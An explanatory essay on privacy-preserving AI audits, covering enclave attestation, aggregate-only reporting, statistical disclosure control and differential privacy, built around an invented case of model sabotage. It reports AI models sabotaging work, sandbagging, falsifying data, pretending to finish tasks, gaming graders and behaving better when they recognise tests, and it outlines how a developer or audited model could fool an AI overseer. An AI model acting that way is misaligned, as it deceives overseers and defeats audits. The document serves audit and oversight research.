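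Outsiders also couldn't fully check what the attestation meant. A program's fingerprint is useful only if people know which program it belongs to. The design therefore calls for reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code and get an identical program with the same fingerprint. Google's enclave operating system doesn't allow this because each build uses private signing keys, although an outside party has validated the build process. The evaluators' assurance therefore came partly from the company they were evaluating, though nothing here suggests that Google looked at the questions. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and they deserve credit for disclosing these weaknesses.

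Attestation also doesn't show that the tested model is the one customers use, because it covers the software in the enclave, and the weights are loaded later as data. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a design meant to let users verify that they are interacting with a model that passed its audit. Their prototype ran audit benchmarks on Llama-3.1, a model with public weights.

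The technical report gives the computing overhead as less than 5%, a figure from earlier measurements of NVIDIA's H100 chip. Legal agreements, code review and the coordination they required took the most effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on a single H100, but larger models need many chips. The participants in the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between those chips could reveal proprietary information about the model.

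#### Who received the results

In the general design, the enclave sends only aggregate metrics to the evaluator. According to MINT Research, AVERI decrypted and graded the output itself in the pilot, which suggests it received the model's responses, not just a score. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. The partners published the method but no safety score.

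AVERI, an independent institute, tested a commercial model on questions that the model's developer never saw, but the public did not learn how the model performed. AVERI had the results, so the enclave did not keep them from the public. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it does accept credits for using models from Google DeepMind and other developers. Withholding the score is understandable in a test of a method on a small, year-old model, but it means the pilot provides no evidence on whether an auditor could use this method and then publish a damaging result.

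### A language model as the reader

In these deployments, the auditor had to write each question as a program. This works well for searching documents or running a set of test questions, but no simple program can distinguish covert sabotage from an honest mistake. One proposal is to put a trusted language model in the enclave to read the evidence and return only an agreed answer.

The developer and auditor would first write and sign a plan that specifies the inputs, the model that will read them, its exact instructions and the form of the answer. The developer would then encrypt the transcripts so that only the enclave could open them. The model would judge each transcript against the agreed description of sabotage, and an ordinary program would add up its verdicts. The auditor would receive the number 12, while the transcripts and the model's reasoning would stay in the enclave. If the auditor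 only needed to know whether any sabotage had occurred, the program could restrict the answer to yes or no, which could not contain a trade secret even if the model malfunctioned.

This is a way around the recursive oversight problem, since the overseer sees everything but keeps no memory of it and can't take a job with a competitor. But it's hard to make sure that the overseer judges correctly. Both sides need to be able to examine the overseer model, so its weights would have to be public. A dishonest developer could then experiment on its own copy until it found a sentence that made the model judge any transcript harmless, and plant that sentence in the evidence. The plan could make this harder by listing several models and having the enclave choose one at random, because a trick that fools one model may not fool another. The audited model might also try to deceive the overseer, since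 it wrote the transcripts and is suspected of sabotage.

The reader would also make unintentional mistakes. The proposal lets the developer appeal a false alarm by submitting further evidence to the enclave or agreeing with the auditor on a second question that would settle the matter. The developer would have good reason to appeal a false alarm, but nobody would appeal a case that the reader missed, because the auditor would not know it existed.

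So far the idea exists only as a prototype. It also leaves the developer with a veto, because both the developer and the auditor must sign the plan. A developer who doesn't like the auditor's definition of sabotage can refuse to sign until the auditor narrows it.

### Refusing a question and suppressing an answer

The main objection to this form of output control is that the developer can refuse any question it doesn't like. Beers and Toner acknowledge that owners had the right to approve or deny every research question in the deployments up to that point. The Gemini pilot kept this arrangement.

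Beers and Toner reply that the law could compel companies to answer. They argue that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer conclusive reasons to refuse access, so policymakers can concentrate on giving researchers legal rights. Their example is the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers once the National Science Foundation, a government funding agency, had vetted their projects. They also want the law to protect auditors from account suspensions and legal reprisals.

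A law of this kind could take the decision away from the company, but Beers and Toner overstate how far the technology has removed the reasons for refusing. (OpenMined thanks their research centre at Georgetown University, among others, for early funding and support of PySyft.) The Gemini pilot, which took place after they wrote, still could not bring all the code under the agreed restrictions. A developer may also have a good reason to refuse a particular query, such as one that copies the weights column by column. Whoever took over the decision would have to read the code and judge what it could leak, and an agency that vets whole research projects might not be able to do this.

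A developer can also ask for changes to a question, which attracts less attention than refusing it. In the invented case, it might agree to a count of sabotage only if the count is limited to code that reached a finished product. If that limit excludes 11 of the 12 cases, the auditor can publish only that there was one case in 10,000 transcripts. The statement would be true, but readers would think the problem much rarer than it is.

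A developer that refuses a question prevents the auditor from learning the answer. If it instead lets the auditor count the cases and then removes the figure from the report, the auditor still knows there were 12. They can argue for restoring the figure or, if their contract allows, say publicly that something important is missing, as METR did in its report on Anthropic. A regulator could also demand the figure, or a whistleblower could reveal it.

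If the developer refuses the question, the auditor has only a suspicion. They can't say how serious the finding would have been, because there may have been nothing to find. A regulator also has no result to demand, unless the developer has done the count privately.

Refusals are therefore usually harder for the public to notice than redactions, which may leave a black bar on the page. A refused question leaves no gap, so readers may assume that the auditor had no other questions. If an auditor proposes ten questions and the developer refuses the three that would have embarrassing answers, the report will contain seven accurate and reassuring results. Readers of the Dailymotion study learn that the algorithm doesn't favour suggestive videos, but not whether the researchers would rather have asked about extremist ones.

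Keeping a record of refusals would make them easier to see. The 2024 trial gave both organisations a shared log of actions in the project. A developer and an auditor could agree at the start to publish a list of refused questions and the developer's reasons, both worded generally enough not to give away the test. Readers could then see whether the developer mostly refused questions that involved trade secrets or questions likely to produce unfavourable results. The list would still leave out questions that an auditor didn't submit because they expected a refusal and hoped to be invited back.

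## Aggregate-only reporting and limits on the size of outputs

A developer that doesn't want to judge every question can limit the form of the answers instead. Under aggregate-only reporting, an auditor may take out counts, rates and averages, but not individual records, transcripts or internal artefacts such as the sabotage vector. A volume cap is a cruder limit that restricts only how many bytes may leave each day, regardless of their content.

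MORF, a platform for education research, shows how aggregate-only reporting can replace approval of individual questions. According to *ReLEAF* (2026), MORF returned only common measures of how well a researcher's model made predictions, such as accuracy and precision. This protected the privacy of the people in the data and spared researchers an application process that often takes months elsewhere. A developer could likewise agree on the permitted measures once and let the auditor use them to answer any question, so the developer could no longer refuse the question about sabotage.

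### How research facilities check results

Health services and statistics offices have long experience with this kind of reporting. They let researchers read individual confidential records inside secure facilities, known as trusted research environments, but a checker reviews each result before it leaves. Statisticians call this review statistical disclosure control.

The first test is usually a minimum count of the people behind each figure. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) explains that a figure based on one person describes that person, and a figure based on two lets either of them work out something about the other. Three is therefore the smallest number with a clear statistical justification. Most organisations now require 5 or 10, to leave a margin for error.

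Hiding a small number is not enough if readers can calculate it from the others. Suppose the auditor in the invented case splits the 12 sabotage transcripts into 10 from coding tasks and 2 from research tasks. With a minimum count of 10, the checker hides the 2, but anyone can subtract 10 from 12. The checker also has to hide either the 10 or the total, a step statisticians call secondary suppression. *CSO Guidance on Tabular SDC*, Linehan and Dineen's manual for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, covers several methods for choosing what else to hide.

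Dominance rules apply when many records contribute to a figure but one or two largely determine it. Ritchie gives an example with 20 amounts of money, of which the largest are £2,301 and £624 and most of the rest are £4. If these were the costs of 20 training runs in thousands of pounds, the average would be about £161,000, and it would pass a minimum count of 10 because it covers 20 runs. But a rival could multiply the average by 20, guess that one flagship run accounts for most of the total, and estimate roughly what that run cost.

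One common rule blocks a figure if the two largest values make up 90% or more of the total, and this average narrowly fails it. Another rule is meant to prevent the owner of the second-largest value from closely estimating the largest. It requires the sum of all values below the top two to be at least 10% of the largest. Here the sum is about 13% of the largest, so the average passes. Two reasonable rules can therefore give different results for the same number, and someone has to choose between them.

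### Fixed rules or a checker's judgement

Facilities also differ in how strictly they apply their rules. According to *Quantitative Data*, an online guide for output checkers, official statistics generally follow fixed rules, while research environments are more likely to rely on judgement. In the UK, the Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* sets out minimum requirements for government departments to follow before any public release. Under fixed rules, a figure that fails is not released, whereas a judgement-based system treats the same threshold as a rule of thumb. A researcher can ask for an exception if the result is safe, the detail matters and such requests are rare, and the checker can demand a higher threshold for sensitive data.

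Tables containing zeros show why some facilities prefer judgement to fixed rules. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) compares two such tables. One shows that nobody in a region earns more than a certain amount, which reveals something about everyone who lives there. The other shows that nobody born without a particular organ developed cancer of that organ, which reveals nothing. A fixed rule about zeros would treat both tables the same way.

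Their software, ACRO, automates the routine part of the work. A researcher types "acro" in front of an ordinary command for making a table, and the software produces the table and tests each cell. By default it requires a count of at least 10, applies the two dominance rules with the limits above and treats zeros as revealing. A "pass" means only that the table met these minimum checks, and a human still reviews it. If a table fails, the researcher has to give a reason for releasing it anyway. In the paper's example, the software accepts the reason "Trust me, I'm a professor!" and passes it on to the human checker.

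This division of labour suits research, where Ritchie's guide estimates that 90% of requests are standard and only 1% involve a new type of statistic. In an AI audit, however, it matters whether the checker has a stake in the result, which is rarely a concern in a health facility. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes output checkers as trained people who are independent of the analyst. An employee of the developer would be independent of the auditor, but would still work for the company that a damaging finding would embarrass.

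Fixed rules have an advantage in audits, though not in research, because if both sides agree on them before anyone sees a result, the developer can't raise the reporting threshold after learning the count. But they also prevent anyone from making an exception for a small but alarming number. A sensible compromise would be to release anything that passes the rules and let someone employed by neither side decide on exceptions.

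That person could use Ritchie's approach to risk, which is to assume that a result is safe and then look for a specific, plausible chain of events through which it could do harm. Ritchie contrasts this with endless "what if?" objections, which no researcher can fully answer. A developer would find it hard to describe how "12 in 10,000" could reveal a trade secret.

Research facilities assume that vetting will keep out researchers who would deliberately smuggle out data, and developers may not accept that assumption. The facilities' checkers look only for mistakes and poor statistics because, in Ritchie's view, they probably couldn't detect deliberate smuggling. A dishonest evaluator could, for example, hide a message in the last digits of a long decimal. Rounding would remove most of the room for such a message, but developers who fear spies will still care who the auditor is.

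### How two safe figures can reveal a third

Suppose an auditor reports that a model failed on 37 of 500 dangerous prompts. The developer objects that one prompt was unfair, so the auditor drops it and reports 36 failures on the remaining 499. Both counts are well above 10, but anyone who knows which prompt the auditor dropped can compare them and learn that the model failed on it. If the prompt asked for help with a particular weapon, that reader now knows that the model may provide it. If the second count had still been 37, the reader would have learned that the model passed.

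This is differencing, the same subtraction that revealed a student's age from two class averages. Hiding small cells doesn't prevent it, because neither figure is small. ACRO doesn't look for it across separate tables either, because it checks each table as the researcher produces it and would need to find all the earlier ones for comparison. Ritchie thinks raising the minimum count helps a little, because two published groups are then less likely to differ by exactly one record.

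Ritchie also notes that there is very little evidence that differencing is a real problem in research, where people divide the data in so many ways that two results seldom match closely enough for differencing. Audits are more exposed because auditors deliberately repeat the same test to compare models or follow up a complaint.

Rounding is the simplest remedy. To one decimal place, 37 of 500 is 7.4% and 36 of 499 is 7.2%, so a reader can infer from the drop that the model failed the disputed prompt. To the nearest whole per cent, both are 7%, and they would be 7% even if the model had passed it. The auditor could also settle the list of prompts before running the test and publish only one figure, or publish both with random noise added, as in differential privacy.

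### Rare events and worst cases

With a minimum count of 10, the auditor can report that it found 12 sabotage transcripts. If it had found 3, the rule would have suppressed the number, although a model that sabotaged its work three times is still worth knowing about. The rule also favours a developer whose model misbehaves rarely over one whose model does so often, even if the rare cases are much worse.

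Readers can infer more from a blank if the rule allows zeros. The blank then means the auditor found between one and nine cases, so readers at least know the problem exists. If the rule also hides zeros, as ACRO does by default when the user turns on suppression, the blank could mean anything from no cases of sabotage to nine. A developer with a clean record should object to this as much as the auditor does.

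Minimum counts exist to protect people, and the total number of failures in a model's internal tests usually identifies nobody. It makes more sense to apply the minimum only to breakdowns that could identify someone, such as counts of sabotage cases for each employee or customer. In those breakdowns, the checker should also count people instead of transcripts. Ritchie warns that several records may belong to a single respondent, and 12 transcripts could all come from one engineer's project.

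Where a minimum group size applies, auditors can at least report how often it caused results to be withheld. *A Calculus Gradient* (2026), a study of students' mathematics results at an American university, used software that withheld results for any group of fewer than ten students and recorded how many groups were affected. If an audit report mentioned "four results withheld because of small counts", readers could ask about them.

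#### What an average leaves out

Readers can't tell from a rate or an average how bad the worst case was. Suppose the auditor scores each of the 12 sabotage cases from 1 (trivial) to 10 (catastrophic). If eleven cases score 1 and one scores 10, the average is 1.75. The average is the same if nine score 2 and three score 1, even though none of those cases was catastrophic.

The highest value in a group often belongs to a single record, so statistical checkers restrict it. ACRO doesn't allow the highest or lowest value for any subgroup in a table, and Ritchie recommends that automatic checkers block such values unless a researcher obtains an exception. That is sensible for salaries, but in a safety audit the highest severity score may be the most important number in the report. Developers and auditors who copy the rules of research facilities would need to leave out this rule.

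Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a web page with one-line summaries of the company's evaluations, shows that a few words can change how much a summary tells readers about a model's behaviour. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, Apollo reported "low rates of covert deceptive behavior, sandbagging, and sabotage" (sandbagging means deliberately underperforming), similar to those of two earlier models. Readers can use that line to compare models, but they can't tell what the sabotage consisted of. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Apollo wrote that the model sometimes falsifies data, pretends to have finished tasks, breaks rules or denies what it did. Neither summary includes a transcript, but the second gives a much better idea of the behaviour.

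#### What zero failures means

An auditor who sees no failures in 1,000 independent runs can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. For other numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. At a million uses a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures a day.

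Reporting the zero is therefore almost useless without the number of runs, which reveals no secret and should always be included. The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble ordinary use. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests at the highest rate Apollo had observed up to May 2026.

### Limits on how much data can leave

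A volume cap works best for very large secrets. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Under a cap of 10 megabytes a day, a thief would need about 270 years to remove it. If the thief compressed the weights to half their size, removing them would still take about 137 years. Enforcing the cap doesn't require the developer to understand what the auditor is sending, or anyone to decide whether a finding is embarrassing.

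The cap has to suit the information it protects, though. At 10 megabytes a day, someone could extract a small model with 8 billion parameters in a little over two years, or sooner with several accomplices who each had their own allowance. Text takes up less space, and 10 megabytes can hold more than 1.5 million words of plain English. If each of the 10,000 internal transcripts in the invented case contains 50,000 words, the whole collection takes up about 3 gigabytes and could be extracted in 300 days. A single transcript would use only 3% of one day's allowance.

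Apollo Research's essay *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) is useful for thinking about which secrets a cap on output size can protect. Apollo wants outsiders to examine how a model changed during the later stages of training, including intermediate versions, the training data and the developer's reactions to warning signs. It is concerned about scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own goals. Apollo argues that signs of scheming may appear halfway through training but no longer be visible when testers receive the finished model. It says it is very uncertain about this, and it has an interest in the idea because it intends to carry out such assessments itself.

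These assessments would expose some of a developer's most valuable information, which Apollo divides into two kinds. One kind, diffuse intellectual property, is valuable only in bulk. Examples include training data and a model's written chains of reasoning, which a competitor could use in large numbers to train a copy of the model. Apollo thinks developers can protect this material by keeping all the analysis on their own machines and limiting how fast data can leave them.

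Concentrated intellectual property, such as the details of an algorithm, the design of a model or the sources of its training tasks, fits in a few sentences or less. A cap on output size can't protect it, because an auditor can remember it without sending any data. As Apollo puts it, "once the evaluator knows it, no network control can un-know it." The standard protection is a non-disclosure agreement.

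A cap on output size helps less as an assessment goes deeper. An auditor who only questions intermediate versions of a model handles mostly material in which sensitive information is spread thinly. To make sense of the training transcripts, the auditor also needs to know what the training rewarded and how the developer filtered out bad attempts, and a short output can reveal those facts. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, whose secrets have lost much of their value, or with only the data used between two versions that behave very differently.

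Apollo also points out that other industries already trust outsiders with such knowledge. Financial auditors see unpublished company results, and chip factories handle the designs of competing clients. These comparisons support giving auditors access, but they are less relevant to publication, because a chip factory never has to tell the public what is wrong with a client's design.

### Can readers check a conclusion from aggregates?

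In Apollo's plan, an independent assessor could review the sensitive material and report only a conclusion, for example that no intermediate version of a model was gaming its training for a dangerous purpose. Readers would have to trust this conclusion. Aggregates are clearly better, because readers can compare them across models and over time and check whether they support the auditor's wording.

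Aggregate results can also reveal problems. MINT Research describes an Apollo study of intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with whatever would grade it, against the developer's wishes, 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. These two percentages are enough to show that something went wrong during training, but they reveal almost nothing about how the training worked.

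But percentages can't show whether the auditor labelled the cases correctly, and reporting more aggregates would only partly check this. Two people could label the transcripts separately and report how often they agreed. Someone could also reread a random few hundred of the 9,988 unflagged transcripts and report how many cases the first search missed.

A few vetted transcripts would let readers check the label themselves. Suppose the auditor publishes three of the 12, chosen at random, and readers agree that all three show sabotage. If half of the 12 were honest mistakes, the chance of drawing three true cases would be only about 9%. If three of the 12 were mistakes, the chance would be about 38%. Three transcripts are therefore good evidence against a badly inflated count, but readers could easily miss a small error.

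This works only if the transcripts are chosen at random, because a developer would prefer the mildest cases and an auditor might prefer the most dramatic. Adding the worst case, clearly marked as such, would help, since a random draw will probably miss it. Apollo suggests, for a different purpose, that a developer could show an auditor just the examples with the highest scores, or those on which automated graders disagreed most. Publishing one of the disputed examples would show readers how the auditor judged a borderline case.

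Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish even in part. For research on hazardous pathogens, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes releasing only aggregates, statistics or vetted summaries that nobody could use as instructions. A summary can convey how serious a case was, but readers then depend on the auditor's wording again.

Aggregates are weakest as evidence when the developer produces them. Apollo mentions an arrangement in which the auditor sends grading instructions and the developer runs them and reports the scores. The auditor then can't easily tell whether the scores describe the real data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used 1,500 small classifiers to simulate a related trick, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They found that access to the model's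 internals was decisive for catching it. Small classifiers are very different from frontier models, but the result is a reason to let the auditor compute the aggregates, even if the auditor may take away nothing else.

### The four outputs under both controls

The two controls affect the auditor's four proposed outputs very differently. The sizes below assume a 50,000-word transcript and a vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers.

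| Output | Aggregate-only reporting, minimum count of 10 | Cap of 10 megabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| The count: 12 in 10,000 | Allowed, though a count of 3 would not be | Allowed: a few bytes |
| One full transcript | Blocked without an exception | Allowed: about 300 kilobytes |
| The vector | Blocked as an internal artefact | Allowed: about 8 kilobytes |
| The sentence about the reward | Blocked | Allowed: about 100 bytes |

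All four outputs would fit into the first day's allowance, with room for about 30 more transcripts. In this case the cap protects only the weights, so a developer worried about revealing its training methods will want a second control.

The vector is a harder case for aggregate-only reporting than the table suggests. It comes from averages, one of them over passages from 12 transcripts, so a checker who applied only the minimum count would approve it. The checker also couldn't tell from reading the vector what information it reveals. Research facilities have the same difficulty with trained models. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) points out that checkers can read a table or a graph, but most models are far too complex to check by hand.

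Progress since then has been limited. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* notes that a standard handbook for checkers still doesn't address machine learning models. The paper also describes SACRO-ML, a software package that attacks a trained model to test whether it reveals whose data went into it. That test protects people in the data, but a developer would mainly want to know what the vector reveals about the model. Until someone builds a test for this, an aggregate-only agreement should list the permitted statistics by name instead of allowing "averages" in general.

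The auditor could replace part of the sentence about the reward with a statistic, for example that all 12 cases came from tasks with the same, unnamed type of reward. Readers would learn that the sabotage probably had a single cause that the developer could fix, and rivals would learn very little. However, Ritchie's guide tells checkers to look out for figures of 0% and 100%, because these describe every member of a group, so the auditor would have to request an exception to publish the most useful number in the report.

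## Differential privacy and what it does to an audit finding

A minimum count leaves a blank in the report wherever the auditor found only a few cases. Adding random noise instead lets the auditor publish a figure for every question, but each figure is slightly wrong. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough. It also limits differencing, because subtracting one noisy figure from another no longer reliably reveals a single record.

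*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the definition of differential privacy, under the name "ε-indistinguishability", and the basic method for achieving it.

### The definition

The definition of differential privacy compares neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. In the invented case, one dataset is the 10,000 internal transcripts, 12 of which show sabotage. Replacing one of those 12 with a harmless transcript gives a neighbouring dataset in which 11 show sabotage.

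A mechanism *M* takes a dataset and returns an answer that depends partly on chance. It is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets *D* and *D*′ and every set *A* of possible answers,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *A*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *A*]

In words, changing one record can't make any answer more than e^ε times as likely. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the guarantee is. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at an epsilon of 0.1, 2.7 at an epsilon of 1 and 20 at an epsilon of 3. Many real systems use a looser version that adds a tiny number, δ (delta), to the right-hand side. Delta is roughly the chance that the e^ε limit doesn't hold.

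Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, explain what these factors mean for someone trying to work out whether a particular record is in the data. If this person accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, they will detect a record that is there at most e^ε × 5% of the time. This limit is 5.5% at an epsilon of 0.1, hardly better than guessing, and about 14% at an epsilon of 1. At an epsilon of 3 it reaches 100% and no longer restricts detection.

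### How much noise a count needs

The noise has to hide the largest difference that one record could make to the answer. Dwork and colleagues call this the sensitivity of the question. For a question *f*,

Δ*f* = max |*f*(*D*) − *f*(*D*′)|

where the maximum runs over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. One transcript can change a count by at most 1, so a count has a sensitivity of 1.

The Laplace mechanism publishes *f*(*D*) + *Y*, where *Y* is a random number with the probability density

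(ε / 2Δ*f*) × e^(−ε|*y*| / Δ*f*)

The noise distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides, so small errors are common and large ones are rare. If the true counts are 12 and 11, the densities at a published number *t* are proportional to e^(−ε|*t*−12|) and e^(−ε|*t*−11|), respectively. The distances from *t* to 12 and to 11 differ by at most 1, so the ratio of the two densities is never more than e^ε, as the definition requires.

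The chance that the error is larger than *r* is e^(−ε*r*/Δ*f*). Setting this to 5% gives *r* = Δ*f* × ln 20 / ε, or about 3Δ*f*/ε. The published count is therefore within 3 of the true count 95% of the time at an epsilon of 1, and within 30 at an epsilon of 0.1, whatever the size of the dataset.

Other results need far more noise than a count. If the auditor scores each case from 1 to 10 for severity, a single transcript can move the highest score from 1 to 10, so the sensitivity is 9. At an epsilon of 1, the 95% range is ±27 on a ten-point scale. The vector that marks sabotage needs even more noise. Suppose each of its 4,096 numbers is an average over the 12 transcripts of values between −1 and 1. Changing one transcript can move each average by 2/12, which adds up to a sensitivity of about 683. The 95% range for each number is then about ±2,000, which makes the vector useless.

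### The privacy budget

An auditor could ask for the same count many times and average the answers until the noise cancelled out. The rule for composition, meaning the combined effect of several answers, accounts for this. If the answers have epsilons of ε₁ to ε*ₖ*, the whole series has an epsilon of at most

ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₖ*

The privacy budget is the highest total privacy loss that the data's owner allows. If the auditor splits a budget of 1 equally across 50 counts, each count gets 0.02, and the noise added to it has a 95% range of about ±150.

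| | 95% range | Published figure if the true count is 12 | Published rate if the true rate is 40% (4,000 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One count, epsilon 1 | ±3 | 9 to 15 | 39.97% to 40.03% |
| One count, epsilon 0.1 | ±30 | −18 to 42 | 39.7% to 40.3% |
| Each of 50 counts, total epsilon 1 | ±150 | −138 to 162 | 38.5% to 41.5% |

The sum is only an upper limit on the total privacy loss. More careful accounting gives a lower total, so the auditor can add less noise for the same budget. With noise drawn from a bell curve and a delta of one in a million, the range for the 50 counts falls to about ±75.

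Planning the questions together helps much more. Dwork and colleagues show that a breakdown into separate categories has a sensitivity of 2 however many categories there are, since changing one transcript takes 1 from one category and adds 1 to another. If the 50 counts are sabotage cases in 50 kinds of task that don't overlap, each has a range of ±6 at a total epsilon of 1. But the auditor must choose the categories before seeing any answers, which is difficult in exploratory work.

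The auditor can also choose each question based on earlier answers, and the privacy guarantee still holds. The server refuses a question if it would make the series of questions too sensitive, which the auditor can calculate in advance from the questions alone. A refusal therefore reveals nothing about the data. A refusal by a developer who reviews questions by hand can reveal something, because the developer may already know that the answer is embarrassing.

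### Why rare failures disappear

At an epsilon of 0.1, a true count of 12 produces a published figure of zero or less about 15% of the time. A model with no sabotage would produce a published figure of 12 or more equally often, so an honest developer has as much reason as the auditor to dislike the added noise.

A better statistical method can't recover what the noise hides, because the privacy guarantee covers small groups as well as single records. Kifer and colleagues note that any group of *k* records is protected at *k* × ε. For the 12 sabotage transcripts, an ε of 0.1 becomes 1.2. A test with a 5% false alarm rate could then detect the sabotage at most 17% of the time.

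At an epsilon of 1, 12 cases stand out clearly from the noise, but a single case does not. If the auditor found one transcript in which the model tried to disable its own monitoring, the published count would be 1, give or take 3. Readers could not tell whether the transcript existed, as the definition of differential privacy requires.

The same problem affects small subgroups. A planned breakdown of the 10 cases from coding tasks and 2 from research tasks would give 10 ± 6 and 2 ± 6 at an epsilon of 1. Readers would learn that coding tasks probably have a problem, but they would learn nothing useful about research tasks.

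### Who gets the protection

Differential privacy serves users best, provided that a "record" means everything about one user. If each conversation is a separate record with an epsilon of 0.1, a user with 200 conversations has a total epsilon of 20, which gives no real protection. Even when a record covers everything about one user, an analysis can harm people by revealing a general pattern. Kifer and colleagues give the example of Facebook likes, which correlate with sexual orientation and political views. A differentially private study could find that correlation, and anyone could then use it to guess these traits in a person whose likes are public.

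Differential privacy protects trade secrets much less, because most of them are facts about the whole dataset. Suppose a developer wants to keep secret that code makes up 30% of its billion training documents. The noise would change an auditor's count of those 300 million documents by about 3, which is too little to hide the 30% figure. Kifer and colleagues warn that differential privacy does not necessarily hide secrets contained in many people's data, since they could be learned even if any one person's data were left out.

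How much differential privacy protects a developer's reputation depends on how common the failure is. The noise can't hide that a model cheated on 40% of its tests, as the table shows, but it completely hides a terrible thing the model did only once. Differential privacy isn't meant to protect reputations, but it most benefits developers whose models fail rarely and severely.

The weights of a single model don't fit the definition of differential privacy. If the dataset has one record, the weights, then every other model is a neighbour. The mechanism would have to give nearly the same answers for every model, so an audit could not distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Treating each of the billions of weights as a separate record avoids this problem, but then the guarantee protects only individual weights, while a rival wants the model's design and abilities, which are spread across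 all of them.

A sentence about the training reward doesn't fit either if the auditor wrote it after reading the transcripts, because no random mechanism was applied between the data and the sentence. But if the auditor saw only noisy answers, whatever the auditor writes from them has the same differential privacy guarantee, because any further processing preserves it. The developer would then not need to check the report for users' private data, though it might still want to look for trade secrets.

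### Publishing the noise

A developer can publish exactly how it added the noise without weakening the protection. Gong (2020), in *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy*, argues that this is a major advantage over older methods, such as swapping details between records, which depend on keeping the procedure secret. A reader who sees "14, epsilon 1" can work out that the true count is probably between 11 and 17, and can rule out zero because the chance of noise that large is less than one in a million.

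Gong shows what happens when analysts don't know about the noise. Suppose *y* rises by 4 whenever *x* rises by 1, and someone adds noise to both. An analyst who treats the noisy figures as exact will underestimate the slope by the factor

V(*x*) / (V(*x*) + σ²)

where V(*x*) is the variance of *x* and σ² is the variance of the noise in *x*. In Gong's example, V(*x*) is 10 and the noise, at an epsilon of 0.25, has a variance of 32. The estimated slope would approach 0.95 instead of 4, however much data the analyst collected. In her simulations with ten data points, the naive 95% confidence regions rarely contained the true values. Once the calculation took the noise into account, most of them did, though the regions were larger.

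An audit could easily compare how often different tasks used a certain reward with how often the model sabotaged those tasks. Readers who ignored the noise added for differential privacy would then underestimate how much the reward mattered. A developer that kept its noise method secret would benefit from their mistake.

### Protecting the auditor's hidden test

Noise can also protect the auditor's secrets from the developer. A developer who learns its score after every attempt can gradually tune a model to a hidden test without ever reading the questions. The model then overfits, meaning it does better on this test but not on new questions.

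*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., *Science*, 2015) proposed a remedy. A holdout is data that researchers keep back for testing. In an audit, the developer would have practice questions and the auditor would hold the hidden ones. After each attempt, a program compares the model's scores on the two sets. If the scores roughly agree, the program reports only the practice score, which the developer already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, which also includes some noise, it reports the hidden score with noise added. The developer learns that the model has overfitted but learns very little about any one hidden question.

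Without the comparison, adding noise to every score would use up the budget too quickly. On a test of 500 questions, one score at an epsilon of 1 has a range of ±3 questions, or 0.6 percentage points. If the developer makes 50 attempts on a total budget of 1, each score's range grows to ±150 questions, or 30 percentage points. The reusable holdout uses the budget mainly when the two scores disagree, so a developer that doesn't overfit can make many more attempts.

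### Differential privacy in the PySyft deployments

The Christchurch Call project, in which outside researchers studied Dailymotion's recommendations, also included LinkedIn. OpenMined's case study in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques reports that four researchers queried logs of user interactions at the two companies. The companies set the privacy budget, and PySyft enforced it automatically. The first researcher collected descriptive statistics that the others could build on. This conserves the budget, because reusing a published answer uses no more of it.

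The case study concludes that information about individuals "could not be leaked" and that researchers still got accurate answers. The first claim is too strong, since differential privacy limits leakage but doesn't eliminate it. The case study doesn't give the epsilon, so readers can't check either claim or tell how large an effect the noise could have hidden in the Dailymotion study.

Research on differentially private audits has mainly concerned fairness, such as whether a model treats men and women alike. *P2NIA* (2025), which proposes a new method for such audits, points out that earlier work protected the auditor's queries but not the data of the company under audit. In a white-box audit, the main thing to protect is the developer's data.

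### Facebook's URL dataset

Facebook has run the largest experiment in giving outside researchers noisy data about a company's product. In April 2018 it agreed to share data on how people used web links on its platform, so academics could study the platform's effect on elections. Social Science One, an academic body led by Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, would choose the researchers.

Facebook first planned to release exact counts for groups of users. According to Kifer and colleagues, it changed the plan after privacy experts objected that grouping gave no substantial privacy guarantee. Facebook paid for their paper and employed one of its authors for part of the work, though the outside authors kept editorial control. King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, blame the company's cautious reading of privacy law, a reading they disputed.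 They accepted differential privacy as "a technological solution to a political problem". The project took 20 months instead of the two they had expected.

#### The complaints about noise

The first noisy version of Facebook's data came out in September 2019. Francis (2020), in *Dear Differential Privacy*, complained that Facebook had removed all information about users' age, gender, location and politics, and added noise with a standard deviation of 200 to every count. He asked the twelve groups of grant holders about the data. Four replied, and all four were essentially unable to do the research they had proposed.

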